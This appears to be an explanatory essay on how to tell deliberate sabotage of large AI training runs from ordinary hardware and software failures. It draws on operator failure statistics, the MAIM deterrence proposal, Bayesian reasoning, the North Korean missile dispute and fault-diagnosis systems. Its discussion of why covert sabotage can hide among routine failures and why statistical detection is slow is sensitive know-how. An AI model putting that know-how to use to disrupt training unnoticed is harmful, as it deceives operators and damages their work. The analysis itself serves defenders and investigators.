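# Telling sabotage from ordinary failure when AI training is disrupted

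## How training runs fail, and why sabotage could pass unnoticed

A training run is the computation in which a large AI model learns its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. It takes weeks or months and uses thousands of processors at once. A person, organisation or state sabotages a training run by disrupting or degrading it on purpose. The sabotage is covert if the saboteur wants it to pass for an accident, or at least wants to stay unknown.

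Training runs fail constantly, and engineers have to work out why. The cause also matters for deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed that states could restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. For both engineers and strategists, the difficulty is that a stopped run can look much the same whatever stopped it. A worn chip, a programming mistake and a hostile intruder can each leave a frozen job and no error message.

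### How a training run works

The processors are mostly GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications in parallel, usually eight to a server. A run advances in steps. In each step, every group of GPUs takes its own batch of training data, computes how far the model's predictions miss (the loss), and works out the gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. The groups then add up their gradients over the network and apply the same correction to every copy of the model, so the copies match when the next step begins. In Meta's large-scale tests, an ordinary step took about 20 seconds.

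No GPU can continue until the others have delivered their results to be added up, so one failed machine stops the whole run and a slow one delays it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence at Meta. All the machines stop, software finds a replacement for the broken one, the GPUs reconnect to each other, and the run resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Any work since that checkpoint is lost. Operators who save to remote storage may do so only every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Salpekar and colleagues found that the restart itself took up to ten minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. They have built a system that restarts only the affected portion of the machines while the rest carry on, which cuts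 the stall to about three minutes, but most large training systems still stop and restart as a whole.

Many faults produce no useful error message. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit when a log entry or exit code points to its source, and implicit when the job hangs, slows down or starts learning strangely. Silent data corruption (SDC), in which a defective chip returns a wrong number without raising an error, is among the hardest faults to catch. Because the GPUs add up their gradients, one wrong value can reach every copy of the model. The visible result is often a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training error. Bad data, faulty code and unstable arithmetic also cause loss spikes, and tampering could too. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance tend to blame software first and sometimes spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't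 exist. SDC is fairly regular at scale. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of chip faults in training, cites a Google estimate of one SDC event every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models.

### How often runs stop

Much of the literature takes its baseline from Meta's Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is dated, because hardware and practice have changed, but it is still unusually detailed. It reports that the run stopped 466 times over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Operators planned 47 of those stops, for firmware upgrades and changes to configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

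Two published figures from this run are misleading. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, which works out to a hardware failure roughly every four hours. Wan and colleagues write that Meta saw one every 2.78 hours, and Zheng and colleagues repeat it, but that figure comes from dividing 54 days by all 466 stops, including planned maintenance and software bugs. The other error is in Meta's own table, which gives faulty GPUs a 30.1% share of interruptions. The table lists 148 such interruptions, and its counts add up to 419, so the share should be 35.3%. The same error affects Meta's total for all GPU-related problems, which is printed as 58.7% but should be 64% by the table's counts.

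The newer Meta figures cover a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 unexpected interruptions, at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day. At eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. The rate is lower than Llama 3's, which was about 3.8 by the same calculation.

Scaling up offsets the improvement. If each server fails *r* times a day on average, a run on *N* servers can expect 1/(*N* × *r*) days between failures, so doubling the number of servers halves the interval. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but their own rate of 2.3 failures per 1,000 servers a day would give one every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure roughly matches the measured rate of 6.5 that *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports for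 an older Meta cluster of 16,000 GPUs.

Other operators report broadly similar rates. *Minder*, by Deng, Shi and colleagues at ByteDance and its academic partners, reports about two faults a day for an average large training task, based on data from 2023. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers. That is only about one failure every three days, but still about five a day per 1,000 servers. The broadest count is from Wan and colleagues, who logged 55,365 incidents in three months across 778,135 jobs on ByteDance's platform, including 9,582 in which engineers had stopped the job themselves to change code or data.

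### What the operators left unexplained

Failures without a confirmed cause are the obvious place to look for sabotage in these counts. Their published share ranges from 1% to 67%.

| Source | What the operator counted | Entries without a clear cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 419 unexpected interruptions | 7 timeouts, filed under "Unknown" | 1.7% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | 678 unexpected interruptions | 7 "Unknown"; with 61 timeouts added, 68 | 1.0%; 10.0% |
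| Deng and colleagues | Seven months of faults | "Others" | 10.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | 45,783 failures, leaving out manual restarts | 6,096 implicit failures | 13.3% |
| Lablup | 17 failures | 5 "Others" | 29.4% |
| Kokolis and colleagues | Hardware failure rates on two clusters | Servers that stopped responding | about 35% and 67% |

Most of this spread probably comes from differences in how failures were classified. When GPUs take too long to exchange data, a watchdog program ends the job. Meta filed these timeouts under "Unknown" in 2024 but listed them separately in 2026, and the "Unknown" share shrank to 1%. Yet a timeout doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Kokolis and colleagues point out that the GPU reporting it may be healthy and waiting for a partner that has crashed or is stuck loading data. If timeouts are counted as unknown, as they were in 2024, the newer run's unexplained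 share is 10%. Faults in the operating system's kernel, which caused another 5.8% of interruptions, could also be counted as unexplained, since Salpekar and colleagues say they may have come from hardware, software or particular workloads.

The ByteDance figure errs in the other direction, because it counts implicit failures, which began without a clear signal but which engineers may well have explained afterwards. (The count of 6,096 comes from the paper's table; the text gives 5,948, which leaves out 148 cases where the arithmetic produced invalid numbers.) For one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues list 92 incidents with ambiguous symptoms, such as hangs, and assign every one to either infrastructure or user code. The classification had no category for any other origin, so these assignments don't show that every incident was fully explained.

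Lablup's 29.4% is based on five events, so one or two more or fewer would change the share a lot, and the category includes servers that had only become slow. The two figures for Meta's research clusters, at the top of the range, are the share of the hardware failure rate that falls under a catch-all status for unresponsive machines. That share is unsurprisingly large, because a machine that has stopped working cannot run its own health checks.

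Sabotage could also go unnoticed among failures with a recorded cause, because a recorded cause is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokolis and colleagues, who call the assignment of causes "a challenging and noisy process", attribute a failure to a fault if monitoring detected the fault in the ten minutes before the job ended or the five minutes after. That rule is sensible for deciding which server to repair, but it establishes only that the fault and the failure happened close together.

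Operators also have good reason not to spend long looking for the cause of a failure. Deng and colleagues found that manual diagnosis took over half an hour on average and sometimes days, possibly with hundreds of machines idle. ByteDance's later system therefore removes whole groups of suspect machines without first establishing which one is at fault. If every test passes, the software treats the trouble as transient and restarts the job. Wan and colleagues report that such restarts cleared 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, cites this figure alongside a 256-GPU study in which restarting the training processes could clear 73%. On the Llama 3 run, people had to intervene significantly only three times in 54 days, and automation handled the rest. These practices keep expensive machines working, but they also mean that many failures are fixed without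 being diagnosed.

So the amount of sabotage could be higher or lower than the unexplained share. If an attacker made GPUs wear out faster, the failures would be correctly listed under faulty GPUs, because the entry records which part failed but not why, and none of these classifications has a category for deliberate acts. It is also possible that ordinary causes account for the whole unexplained share.

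### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, has reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of such a system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Since every major power can reason like this, each should expect any bid for AI dominance to be attacked, which should discourage such bids. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a large datacentre much easier to sabotage than to protect, so they think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

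They arrange the possible actions as a ladder of escalation:

- **Espionage:** intelligence services learn what the rival is building and where.
- **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers quietly degrade a run by interfering with its data, model or hardware, so that the finished model disappoints. The authors also place here cyberattacks that make GPUs fail more often.
- **Overt cyberattack:** visible disruption of a datacentre or the power plants that supply it.
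- **Physical attack:** strikes on datacentres or power plants, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
- **Broader hostilities:** large-scale attacks on many datacentres, or threats against things unconnected with AI.

The covert rung depends on Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that training runs are non-deterministic and hard to predict even without bugs, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". They add that some of these attacks would leave few overt signs of intrusion and cause little diplomatic trouble.

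The operators' records partly support this. On a run that already stops eight or nine times a day for ordinary reasons, one more stop would attract no attention. It would also achieve very little, since the operators would only have to restart the run and repeat some work. Quiet damage to the model itself would matter more. Whether it went unnoticed would depend on the randomness of training, which operators can partly remove. Meta and ByteDance both have ways to re-run computations so that healthy machines must give identical results.

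Under the proposal, deterrence also requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. This is in tension with keeping sabotage covert, because a victim who blames a failed run on bad memory chips has not learned that a rival is willing to attack. Whether covert sabotage can deter at all is disputed.

### Three questions about a suspicious failure

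An investigator who suspects sabotage needs to determine whether the disruption was deliberate, who carried it out or ordered it, and what message, if any, it was meant to send. These questions need separate treatment because the evidence for each is different, and a firm answer to one can leave the others open. They are easy to confuse, partly because a plausible story, such as a rival disrupting the run as a warning, can answer all three at once.

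Suppose access records show that somebody used a shared administrator account to damage a run's saved checkpoints and then erased the traces. The act was almost certainly deliberate, but either a resentful employee or a foreign intelligence service could have used the account. Now suppose a known engineer installs a change and the run collapses. Nobody doubts who did it, but it could have been a mistake, since mistakes in code changes cause plenty of failures. Or suppose the victim has established that the act was deliberate and that a particular state ordered it. The state may have wanted to warn the victim off, or only to gain a few months, in which case it would have preferred that the victim never found out.

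When investigators consider motive, they are most likely to confuse the question of whether a run was sabotaged with the question of who might have done it. A rival government that would benefit from a delay is an obvious suspect, and its existence does make an attack somewhat more likely. But the rival had the same motive whenever the run failed because of a loose cable, so suspecting it cannot replace evidence that sabotage occurred.

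A victim who mistakes a hardware fault for an attack may retaliate against a state that did nothing. The opposite mistake leaves an intruder in place, perhaps with access to much more than the training run. A victim who misunderstands what an attack was meant to communicate may treat a limited warning as the start of a wider campaign, or stop a project because of a threat that nobody made.

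## What failure rates can and cannot show

A rise in how often a training run stops is weak evidence of sabotage. Someone quietly breaking machines ought to make a run stop more often than usual, and operators count stops anyway, so an investigator can naturally start with that count. But a small rise takes months to tell apart from bad luck, and even a rise that clearly isn't luck has many possible causes besides an attacker.

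### How long a rise takes to show

Suppose that interruptions strike at random, each independent of the others, at a steady average rate. The number in any period then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average for the period is μ, the probability of exactly k interruptions is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Llama 3's training run averaged 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day. At that rate the formula gives a 5.5% chance of 13 or more in a single day. An operator who treated 13 stops as an alarm would therefore raise about three false alarms over the run's 54 days with nothing wrong. If something doubled the rate, the count would reach 13 on about 78% of days, so the operator would probably notice within a day or so.

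Smaller rises need longer, because the investigator has to wait for the extra failures to outgrow the random scatter. The number of extra failures grows in proportion to time, while the scatter grows only with its square root. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of days needed is approximately

T = (1.645 + 0.842 × √(1 + r))² / (λ × r²)

Here λ is the normal number of interruptions a day and r is the rise as a fraction, so 0.1 means 10%. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. Because r is squared in the denominator, a rise one-tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as long to detect.

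| Rise in the failure rate | Extra interruptions a day | Days needed if failures are random | Days needed if the variance is three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 82 | 246 |

A 10% rise would have added about 42 stops to the whole Llama 3 run, which lasted well under the 82 days. The test would have had roughly a 65% chance of detecting the rise by the run's last day. These figures also assume that the operator knows the normal rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, detecting a small rise takes roughly twice as long.

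### Real failures cluster

The last column of the table is closer to practice, because real failures don't arrive independently. The classic evidence is *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems*, in which Schroeder and Gibson analysed 23,000 failures that Los Alamos National Laboratory recorded between 1996 and 2005. They measured how irregular the gaps between failures were by dividing the variance of the gaps by the square of their average. Random failures give a value of 1. For one machine they studied closely, the value was 3.9 in its early years and 1.9 later.

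If the gaps are independent of each other, the variance of the failure count over a long period exceeds the Poisson value by the same factor. Three times the Poisson variance is therefore a reasonable working figure, and it triples the time needed to detect any given rise in the failure rate. The factor may be lower for a mature system, since the curve that Schroeder and Gibson fitted to the whole cluster in its later years implies only about 1.7. It is surely higher for a new system, because more than 30% of the gaps in the cluster's first years were zero, meaning that two or more machines had failed at the same moment.

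Failures cluster partly because a machine that has just failed is often still faulty. El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, found in the Los Alamos records that an ordinary server had a 0.31% chance of failing on a random day but a 7.2% chance on the day after a failure. The risk also rose to 1.2% for other servers in the same rack, perhaps because they shared a power supply. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of AI cluster reliability, separates random failures from systematic ones, which recur on servers prone to them, and assumes that those servers cannot be identified in advance. On the 63-server cluster that Lablup studied, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of a job.

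The average rate also varies over time, sometimes widely. On the larger of Meta's two research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found that it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. A job using all 2,000 of that cluster's servers would have stopped about five times a day at the low point and 35 times at the peak. These are 30-day averages, so a few unlucky days can't explain the difference. An investigator who had taken a quiet month as the normal rate would have been certain that something was wrong, and would have been right, but the causes that Meta traced were all ordinary.

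### What else raises the rate

A statistically significant rise in failures shows only that something changed, and changes are common in a large cluster. In late 2023, a bug in a driver, the software that controls the GPUs, was the largest source of job failures on Meta's cluster until a patch fixed it. In the summer of 2024, a few servers with bad network links caused another spike. Between the two, Meta added a new check on the connections to its file storage, and failures of those connections soon became prominent in the data. Kokolis and colleagues point out that a new check tends to raise the apparent failure rate by exposing faults that were probably already there. A company that tightens its monitoring because it fears sabotage should therefore expect to see more failures, whether or not there is a saboteur.

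Design flaws and heat can both make hardware fail without sabotage. More than half the failures on one type of Los Alamos machine involved the processor, which had a design flaw. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied a machine whose 18,688 GPUs needed three rounds of repair work, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. They found that a GPU's reliability depended on how well it shed heat, so a failing cooling system could look like an attack on the chips.

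Age has a less predictable effect. On some of the Los Alamos clusters the failure rate dropped within months as administrators fixed the early bugs, but on others it climbed for nearly 20 months before it fell. Schroeder and Gibson suggest that those clusters were the first of their kind and took a long time to reach full use. Workload is another confounder. Failures were twice as common during the busiest hours as in the quietest part of the night, and nearly twice as common on weekdays as at weekends. On one system, three servers that also handled visualisation made up 6% of the machines but accounted for 20% of the failures.

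An investigator can allow for much of this by comparing servers from the same batch that run the same software, at similar temperatures, and do similar work. If only the machines with new firmware are failing, the firmware is the most likely cause. But this doesn't show whether the fault was deliberate, because an attacker who had tampered with the firmware would produce the same pattern.

### From a clue to a probability

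Failure counts are only one sort of clue, and an investigator needs a way to combine them with others. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was sabotage than if there was none. The odds of sabotage before seeing the evidence depend on the base rate, which is how often disruptions of this kind are sabotage.

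Suppose sabotage causes 1 in 1,000 disruptions, an invented base rate equal to odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that the access records show an unapproved change, and that such changes appear in 60% of sabotage cases and 3% of ordinary failures. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds of sabotage become 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. Counting cases shows why the probability is so low despite such a suspicious finding. Among 100,000 disruptions, 100 would be sabotage, and 60 of those would involve an unapproved change. The other 99,900 would be ordinary failures, and about 3,000 of those would also involve an unapproved change.

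A second independent clue of the same strength raises the probability to 29%, and a third raises it to 89%. The base rate matters as much as the clues do:

| Base rate of sabotage | After one clue | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 7% |

Nobody has measured which row is right. Even Los Alamos, whose computers ran simulations for the nuclear stockpile, had no entry for sabotage in its failure records. Administrators could choose human error, environment, network, software, hardware or unknown. The share of failures marked unknown is not a reliable guide to the sabotage rate. It was 20–30% on most of the laboratory's systems, but on one type of machine it fell from over 90% to under 10% within two years as the administrators gained experience. Known cases of sabotage don't give a rate either,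 since they include only the saboteurs who were caught. Even 1 in 1,000 may be high, since applying it to every interruption of a run like Llama 3's would mean an act of sabotage about every four months.

The same calculation applies to a rise in the failure rate. The count test detects a real rise 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, which suggests a likelihood ratio of 16. But that ratio compares a higher failure rate with an unchanged one, and ordinary causes can also raise the rate. If ordinary causes produced a significant rise in, say, 40% of comparable periods without sabotage, the ratio would be only 2. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the probability of sabotage would then rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

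Multiplying the ratios of several clues is valid only if the clues are independent, and they seldom are. On Meta's larger research cluster, 43% of errors on the connection between a GPU and its server came with an alarm that the GPU was missing, and 21% came with a third alarm as well. Kokolis and colleagues expected this, because all three alarms monitor overlapping parts of the same machine. Signs of intrusion can overlap in the same way. An engineer called in at 3 a.m. to rescue a run may log in at an odd hour, make a change without approval and leave a gap in the records. An investigator who treated these as three independent clues would put the probability of sabotage at 89%. The correct ratio for each additional clue is how much more probable it is under sabotage than under ordinary failure, given the clues already counted. If the additional clues are hardly more probable under sabotage,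 the probability stays near 2%.

Searching widely for anomalies causes a different error. Lablup examined 751 measurements around ten GPU failures for early warning signs and found none that stood out consistently across the different kinds of failure. Suppose an investigator checked 751 independent readings after a suspicious crash and found one that should occur by chance only once in 1,000 times. The chance of finding at least one reading that unusual is 53% even without sabotage, so finding one is at most about twice as probable under sabotage as without it. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the investigator would have to ignore any single reading less unusual than about 1 in 15,000, or decide before looking which few records matter.

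The absence of an expected clue is also evidence, though investigators easily forget this. If a thorough search would find traces of an intruder in half of all sabotage cases and almost never in ordinary failures, finding none roughly halves the odds of sabotage.

### The dispute over North Korea's missiles

In 2017 journalists and missile analysts argued in public over whether a high failure rate was evidence of sabotage. The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017) revealed that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. The newspaper used interviews with officials and public records to show that the programme existed, but its case that the programme worked rested largely on failure counts. "The evidence was in the numbers," it wrote, citing mainly an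 88% failure rate for the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile.

A follow-up article the next month, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken*, set out the statistical argument more fully. It gave 5–10% as the usual failure rate for test flights of rockets in development. It also argued that countries normally get better at building missiles, but North Korea had been a reliable producer for decades and then got worse around the time the American programme expanded. Business Insider's *The US has been conducting a secret cyberwar against North Korea's nukes* repeated another comparison, that Russia had a failure rate of only 13% with the same type of missile. Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, said there was "a very strong belief" that American cyber methods had made several tests fail, according to CNN's *Could the US take out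 North Korea’s missiles before launch?* (2017).

The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis answered with a wider count in *Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?* (2017). North Korea had launched 66 missiles since the start of 2014, and 51 had succeeded. The 15 failures were mostly in new designs, while the older Scud and Nodong missiles worked well. New rockets often fail. Lewis said the American Redstone, for example, failed in nine of its first ten launches before it became known for its reliability. He also asked why Iran's missiles weren't failing, since the two countries worked closely on missile development.

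Other analysts had more specific explanations for the Musudan's failures. 38 North's *A Paradigm Shift in North Korea’s Ballistic Missile Development?* (2017) attributed them to the limits of an engine that North Korean engineers had copied from a Soviet submarine missile. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that the army had put the Musudan into service years earlier without testing it, as an emergency capability, and describes the 2016 launches as training exercises by army units. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, doubted that hacking was possible. If the Musudan had kept the guidance system of its 1960s Soviet ancestor, that system was mechanical and had no software to attack.

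The Musudan's 88% failure rate is seven failures in eight launches, and what it shows depends almost entirely on the failure rate it is compared with. If a launch normally has a 10% chance of failing, seven or more failures in eight would happen about once in 1.4 million such series. If the chance is 50%, the probability is 3.5%. If it is 90%, as with Lewis's early Redstones, the probability is 81%, and the failures would need no special explanation. These figures treat the launches as independent, although a design flaw would make one launch after another fail. The two sides disagreed about which earlier rockets the Musudan resembled, and calculations from its eight launches could not settle that. The operator of a new cluster of untried chips has the same problem when choosing an older cluster for comparison.

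The argument from timing is weak for a related reason. North Korea's reliable missiles were Soviet designs or close copies, and its record worsened when it moved on to harder designs. According to Lewis, the Musudan had never flown before its run of failures, so there was no earlier record without American interference to compare them with.

The sceptics' evidence was less decisive than they made it sound. Immature engineering would concentrate failures in new designs, but so could sabotage, because the United States had most reason to attack the newest and most threatening missiles. Lewis's 77% success rate is evidence against a campaign to stop every launch, but it is consistent with one aimed at a few new models. Schiller and Hayes dealt only with hacking, but The New York Times had also reported that President George W. Bush's administration planted defects in parts bound for North Korea's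 missiles, a method that would work on a mechanical system too. John Schilling, another analyst who saw no sign of cyberattacks, thought imported parts and supplies would be an easier target.

Later launches settled little. A newer intermediate-range missile, the Hwasong-12, failed in April 2017 and then flew successfully in mid-May, reaching an altitude of about 2,100 km, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. CSIS's *Hwasong-12 (KN-17)* lists four successes and three failures in at least seven tests. The intercontinental missile that North Korea tested on 4 July used the same engine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On 29 November, a larger intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-15, reached an altitude of nearly 4,500 km, according to The Diplomat's *The Hwasong-15* (2017).

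These flights show that sabotage, if there was any, had not stopped the programme. They fit Lewis's prediction that the engineers would fix their designs or move on to better ones. They could also mean that North Korea had found and fixed the weakness the Americans had been exploiting, since Kim Jong Un had reportedly ordered in late 2016 an investigation into sabotage. Neither reading does much to explain why the Musudans failed.

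The most useful later evidence came from the journalist Bob Woodward, who had access to officials. In his 2018 book *Fear*, he reported that the United States had attacked the guidance and control systems of North Korean missiles around their test launches, with "mixed" results, as the Stimson Center noted. If he is right, some launches may have failed because of sabotage and others for ordinary reasons, and the failure rate can't show which were which. The follow-up article of April 2017 had reported that even the American agencies running the operation found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused a particular failure. A close examination of the wreckage might have settled individual cases, but most of it was at the bottom of the sea.

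## Technical evidence: replay tests and records of change

Unlike someone investigating a lost missile, the operator of a training run can try to reproduce the failure. The last checkpoint, the training data and the code usually survive, so engineers can rerun the same steps on the same machines to see whether the failure recurs. Replays are good at distinguishing faulty hardware from faulty software, but they don't show whether somebody introduced the fault on purpose. Investigators need records of who changed what to determine that.

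A sensible order for an investigation is to look for a failed machine first, then test for defective chips, then test the code, and consider intent last, because innocent causes are common and hostile ones are rare.

### Finding the machine

A single failed machine is hard to spot, because the healthy ones soon report errors too. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud, which rents training clusters to other companies, narrows the search. Its diagnosis software, Aegis, starts with errors that are certain to stop a job, such as a missing GPU, and removes any machine that reports one. If only two machines report broken connections, Aegis removes both. If many do, it checks whether the broken connections all lead to or from one GPU. If they don't, it checks the configuration and the network. If it still finds no cause, the operator takes every machine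 in the job out of service for testing. Aegis examines machines before the network because 71% of the failures that appeared across many machines had nothing to do with the network.

A later version of Aegis uses Alibaba's modified communication library, which counts how many exchanges of results each GPU has started. If one GPU has started 499 and the rest have started 500, that GPU stalled while computing. If all have started 500 but one still has unfinished requests, the problem is in the communication. With these counts, the share of failures Aegis could diagnose without taking machines offline rose from 77% to nearly 100%.

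ByteDance's Minder, by Deng and colleagues, finds faulty machines in a training run by comparing them with one another. The machines share the work evenly, so their processor use, memory use and network traffic should rise and fall together. Minder flags a machine that differs from the others for long enough to rule out a brief glitch. It takes 3.6 seconds on average, and about 90% of the machines it flags are faulty. Its published scores imply that it finds about 88% of the faulty machines. *Guard* describes another system, designed partly to find machines that have slowed down but not failed, which ordinary diagnostics tend to miss.

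If one machine stands out, the investigator can put less weight on causes that would affect every machine, such as a bad batch of data or a general code change. But finding the machine doesn't explain why it failed. Dong and colleagues leave that question to a later analysis, since the urgent task is to remove the machine and resume training.

Ordinary failures can also be selective in ways that look deliberate. In one of Alibaba's cases, engineers could reproduce a failure only on the job's full set of about 1,500 GPUs. They eventually traced it to a network switch that silently dropped packets larger than 1 KB. Alibaba's monitoring had missed the fault because its test packets were only 64 bytes long. Dong and colleagues treat this as an unusual switch failure, even though a fault that affects real traffic but not test packets looks like an attempt to avoid detection.

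### Testing for defective chips

A GPU with silent data corruption may look healthy because the corruption sets off no alarm. The usual check is a stress test, which makes the GPU do heavy arithmetic with known answers. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and built a system, SDCHunter, to find others. They report that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. In their comparison, the chip maker's diagnostic tools found 30%, a popular stress program found 20%, and the best offline test found 37.5%.

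These tests fail because many defects appear only with particular operations and numbers. One of the GPUs made errors in a common number format only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The machines' own monitoring did not reveal the defects either, because memory-error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the chip maker's tools a much better score of about 70%, taken from Wan and colleagues. All three papers draw on ByteDance's clusters, but a likely reason for the gap is how the tested GPUs were selected. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 GPUs, the same number that SDCHunter had found in production. A GPU that failed the ordinary tests before a job began might never have reached SDCHunter, so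 the set would contain mostly hard cases. SDCHunter's own score of 100% would also be unsurprising if it had already found these GPUs. When the researchers injected artificial faults instead, it caught 91%.

Either figure makes a passed test weak evidence that a GPU is sound. A pass lowers the odds that the GPU is defective by about 70% if the tools catch 70% of defective GPUs, and by only about 30% if they catch 30%.

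A GPU can also turn out to be defective after long service. Of ByteDance's cases, 25% came to light before deployment, 25% in the first two months, 10% more within six months, and 40% only after about a year. The chip maker's analysis suggests that repeated heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. It is therefore little evidence of sabotage that a machine worked well for a year and then began to corrupt a run. Zheng and colleagues also found that a defective GPU's error rate usually rises over time, so a rising error rate on one device suggests wear.

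The symptoms can be as misleading as the tests. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, a wrong result on a defective GPU caused the program to crash several lines later with a message about mismatched data sizes. Developers suspected the code at the point of the crash, but that code was correct. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports that corruption from faults deliberately injected into GPU matrix multiplication can resemble harmless numerical noise, but can also produce loss spikes or stop the model from learning. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2026) compares models trained on hardware with real defects to models trained on healthy hardware. The damage depended strongly on how stable the training was, so the size of a disturbance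 is weak evidence of its cause.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Engineers at ByteDance started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs, and the next two went normally. It spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at different steps than before. The engineers reasoned that a coding error would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so they suspected hardware. They stopped the training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

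They were right, but moving spikes don't prove that hardware is faulty, because a software bug can behave in much the same way. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a race condition, an error whose effect depends on which of several simultaneous operations finishes first. It corrupted a few numbers in a run on about a thousand GPUs, and the symptoms appeared at different steps when engineers repeated the run. Five days of experiments failed to find the cause. The bug was in PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for training models, and had been there for seven years.

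A clean rerun also does not prove that the problem is gone. Six of ByteDance's ten runs spiked. If each run had an independent 60% chance of spiking, two consecutive runs would both be clean 16% of the time. Runs 3 and 4 were both clean, so an engineer who had started with them might have concluded that the problem was over.

### How deterministic replay works

Engineers can detect faults much better if healthy machines give bit-for-bit identical results, because any difference then indicates a fault. Training doesn't normally give identical results, because computers round numbers and the order of additions therefore affects the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1. Thousands of GPUs add their results in whichever order is fastest, and a failed network card can change that order, so two healthy runs diverge. Zheng and colleagues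 found that changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a defective GPU did, so engineers can't simply repeat a large job on a few machines and compare the loss curves.

ByteDance removes this variation by fixing the order of additions, the GPU routines and the pattern of communication. Training still involves random choices, such as the order of the data, but the software can reproduce each one exactly. ByteDance keeps these settings on throughout the original run, because a replay would otherwise do different arithmetic from the run that failed.

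SDCHunter then searches in two phases. Each copy of the model spreads its layers over a series of machine groups called stages. In the first phase, SDCHunter divides the copies into two halves, or replicas, and feeds both the same batch of data. Whenever one stage passes results to the next, SDCHunter calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that in practice changes if any of them change. Healthy replicas produce matching hashes. A mismatch narrows the fault to a small group of machines, and if there is no majority to show which replica is wrong, a third on spare machines breaks the tie. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. The operator removes the suspect group, and training resumes within an hour.

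The second phase takes place away from the main run. The suspect group and a healthy group replay the step that went wrong, while SDCHunter compares their hashes layer by layer. The first mismatch identifies the faulty operation and the GPU that performed it. Engineers then replay the same work on that GPU many times to confirm the defect, which also takes under an hour. ByteDance has handled 40 incidents this way.

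The search needs two phases because close inspection is slow. Checking hashes after every GPU operation would add 684% to the running time, while checking only when machines exchange data would add 4.3%. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. It lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, apparently because it changed the timing of the computation.

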